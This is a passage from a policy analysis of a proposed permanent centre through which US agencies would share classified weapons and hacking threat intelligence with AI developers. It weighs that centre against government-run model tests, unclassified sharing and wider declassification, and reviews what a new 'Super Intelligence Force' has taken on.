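Agency officials have an incentive to withhold secrets, because sharing one that later leaks can end their career, while they are seldom blamed for an attack that a developer might have prevented with the information. A centre could change this by recording each request an agency refuses and having a senior official review the refusals every few months.

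A more basic objection is that companies which depend on secrets will become part of the security state. A chief executive who has read a classified report can't explain to customers why the company's model refuses their questions. Officials can revoke the clearances that staff need for their jobs, so those staff may hesitate to criticise the government. Anthropic criticised the government in public and fought it in two courts. A company whose safety team relied on a daily intelligence briefing would have more to lose by doing the same.

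Joint governance reduces this danger only a little, because the government would still own the secrets. A better protection would be a written rule that no agency may end a company's access over an unrelated dispute. Even then, a company should make sure its safeguards would keep working if the briefings stopped.

Frequent contact can build trust where rules don't. An agency and a developer might exchange 50 warnings a year about hacking, and each would soon learn whether the other is reliable, but they might have only one serious biology case in five years. Hersman suggests practising with simulated crises. This would at least show whether people know whom to call, though not how a company behaves when a real report could lead to the loss of a product.

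### Premise 5: A permanent body does this better than case-by-case contact

The simplest argument for a permanent channel is that clearances take time. An engineer needs about eight months to get a Top Secret clearance, so a company that starts the process during a crisis will finish long after the crisis ends. Secure rooms and computers also take time to set up. Another argument is confusion about whom to contact in government. People whom Mitch and colleagues interviewed complained of too many government contact points, and a developer with a worrying biology result may have to choose among half a dozen agencies.

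Permanent sharing schemes have a mixed record, though. Mitch and colleagues warn that industry made little use of many that the government set up, and Homeland Security's automated feed of threat indicators lost most of its content within two years. The National Counterterrorism Center, Hersman's model, did not prevent a well-known failure. In 2009, five years after Congress established it, a man boarded a flight to Detroit with explosives in his underwear, although his father had warned a US embassy about him. The government had the relevant information and a permanent body to combine it, but still missed the threat. The centre's successes are mostly secret, so this one case can't show how effective it is overall.

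A plan very like Hersman's also stalled. In December 2019 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a group of executives from companies that run critical infrastructure, proposed a Critical Infrastructure Command Center, where experts from energy, finance and communications companies would work with intelligence analysts in a classified space. NIAC (2020) told President Trump that it had spent nine months on the idea at his request. NIAC (2021) sent the final plan to President Biden on the day after his inauguration, when the centre was still a proposal thirteen months after it was first recommended. These companies had worked with the government for decades, and AI companies would probably take at least as long.

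Hersman anticipates some of this. She wants to start small, with clear deadlines and only the topics that nobody else covers, and would rather have an imperfect centre soon than a complete one later. The cheapest version would be an office with a phone number, a few cleared officials from each relevant agency, and one or two cleared people from each developer. If nobody called for a year, the government could close it at little cost.

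A permanent office would add the least in hacking, where several channels already exist and contact is frequent. It would add less for nuclear weapons than for biology, because developers already know to call NNSA. It would add the most in biology, where no agency has all the relevant information and cases are too rare for habits to form on their own.

The government would also have to decide which companies to admit. Google already handles classified data, and OpenAI can afford a team of former intelligence officers. A company with 60 employees can't easily spare two of them for eight months of vetting or pay for a secure room. If only the large developers receive the warnings, they will have better safeguards and may advertise this to customers and regulators. Someone trying to build a weapon could then choose the small company's model instead.

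Bringing in every developer would add more people who might leak. The office could instead give full explanations to a few companies, have them build a safeguard classifier, and let others use it through a secure service. The small company's users would then get the same protection, but the company would depend on a rival for an important part of its product. NNSA or CAISI could run the service to avoid this dependence.

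### Three rival designs

The government could do without a fusion centre by testing models itself, by setting up a sharing centre for unclassified information, or by declassifying more.

| Design | What reaches the developer | What an adversary may gain | Who misses out | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion centre | Full explanations, for a few cleared staff | The secret, if someone leaks it | Small companies and most foreign staff | Chemical and biological weapons |
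| Tests inside government | A result, perhaps with a suggested fix | Very little | Makers of open models, under the 2026 framework | Nuclear weapons and advanced hacking |
| Unclassified sharing centre | Indicators and general warnings | A sign that someone has noticed | Companies that don't join | Everyday hacking |
| Wider declassification | Everything the government publishes | The same | Nobody | Hacking methods and statistics on past attempts |

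Government tests rely on only three of the five premises: agencies know something useful, developers can't get it elsewhere, and the two sides cooperate. The other two aren't needed because the secret stays inside government and existing agencies can do the work. If each premise had an independent 80% chance of being true, there would be a 33% chance that all five were true (0.8^5) and a 51% chance that the three were (0.8^3). A working fusion centre would then have to be about 1.6 times as valuable as working tests to be the better choice.

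An explanation could be worthwhile in biology, because it may save a developer from blocking a whole field of research. The gain is smaller for nuclear weapons, since a company can refuse broadly with little effect on its customers. The premises may also be only partly true, and a centre that only half works may still be worth having. Hersman's centre would run classified tests too, so the government wouldn't have to choose between explanations and tests.

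An unclassified sharing centre is the easiest to build. The White House (2026) says it created Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, with the government's existing powers and resources. Mitch and colleagues suggest that developers could begin with a special interest group inside IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's sharing centre, if enough of them want one. This design needs no clearances, avoids most of the risk of leaks, and lets foreign employees take part. But it can't be used to share the knowledge that makes biology and chemistry difficult, so members would learn that a threat exists and have to guess what to do about it.

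Wider declassification would help the most defenders. Hospitals, universities, small developers and allied governments could read what the government published, and engineers could use it directly in their products and debate its accuracy. Agencies already do this for hacking threats. Mitch and colleagues cite an October 2024 assessment by the NSA, the FBI and CISA that described how Iranian hackers were breaking into critical infrastructure by guessing passwords, and what companies could do about it.

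CSET also argues for openness, even about relatively sensitive matters, because it would let the public respond to new capabilities and give other countries less reason for mistrust. Its argument concerns what models can do and the harm they have caused. It is much harder to apply to publishing information about a bottleneck in making a weapon, because weapon makers would read it too.

The government could still publish some facts about weapons at little risk. Developers would set better thresholds if they knew how many groups had seriously tried to make a biological weapon in the past 20 years, and how many of those had a trained scientist. Publishing these numbers wouldn't reveal any technique. A group that the agencies had missed might notice its absence from an exact count and feel safer, but the government could publish a range instead. Officials could do this now, without a fusion centre,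 and it would help every developer.

### What the Super Intelligence Force has taken on

The Force has taken on little of this work so far, at least in public. At its first official meeting, on 15 October 2026, it adopted its charter and chose tasks that mostly bring information from companies to the government. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, will build a system for developers to give early warning of hacks, breaches and jailbreaks. The Force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

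Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the charter calls for a review of how companies now report such incidents and for improvements under existing legal powers. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the Force will consider whether to make reporting a legal duty. None of these accounts mentions a way for companies to receive classified threat information in return.

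Two features of the Force could still lead to a permanent channel. As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton oversees the agencies that hold much of the relevant information and could press them to share it. The Force has also asked the president's science advisers for a study of AI risks that covers biosecurity, the subject Hersman would start with. Stan counts its 120 days from when the charter was adopted, so its recommendations would be due on 12 February 2027 rather than at the start of the month.

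The Force's later work with companies has been about the companies' own controls. On 3 December officials met six companies that had signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. The White House's account of the meeting, as CNA relays it, does not mention sharing threat intelligence.

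It does contain one small example of information going from the government to companies. Officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA has some of the world's best codebreakers, so the assessment may well rest on classified knowledge. If so, the companies and everyone else got the conclusion without the reasons, as they would from a tear line.
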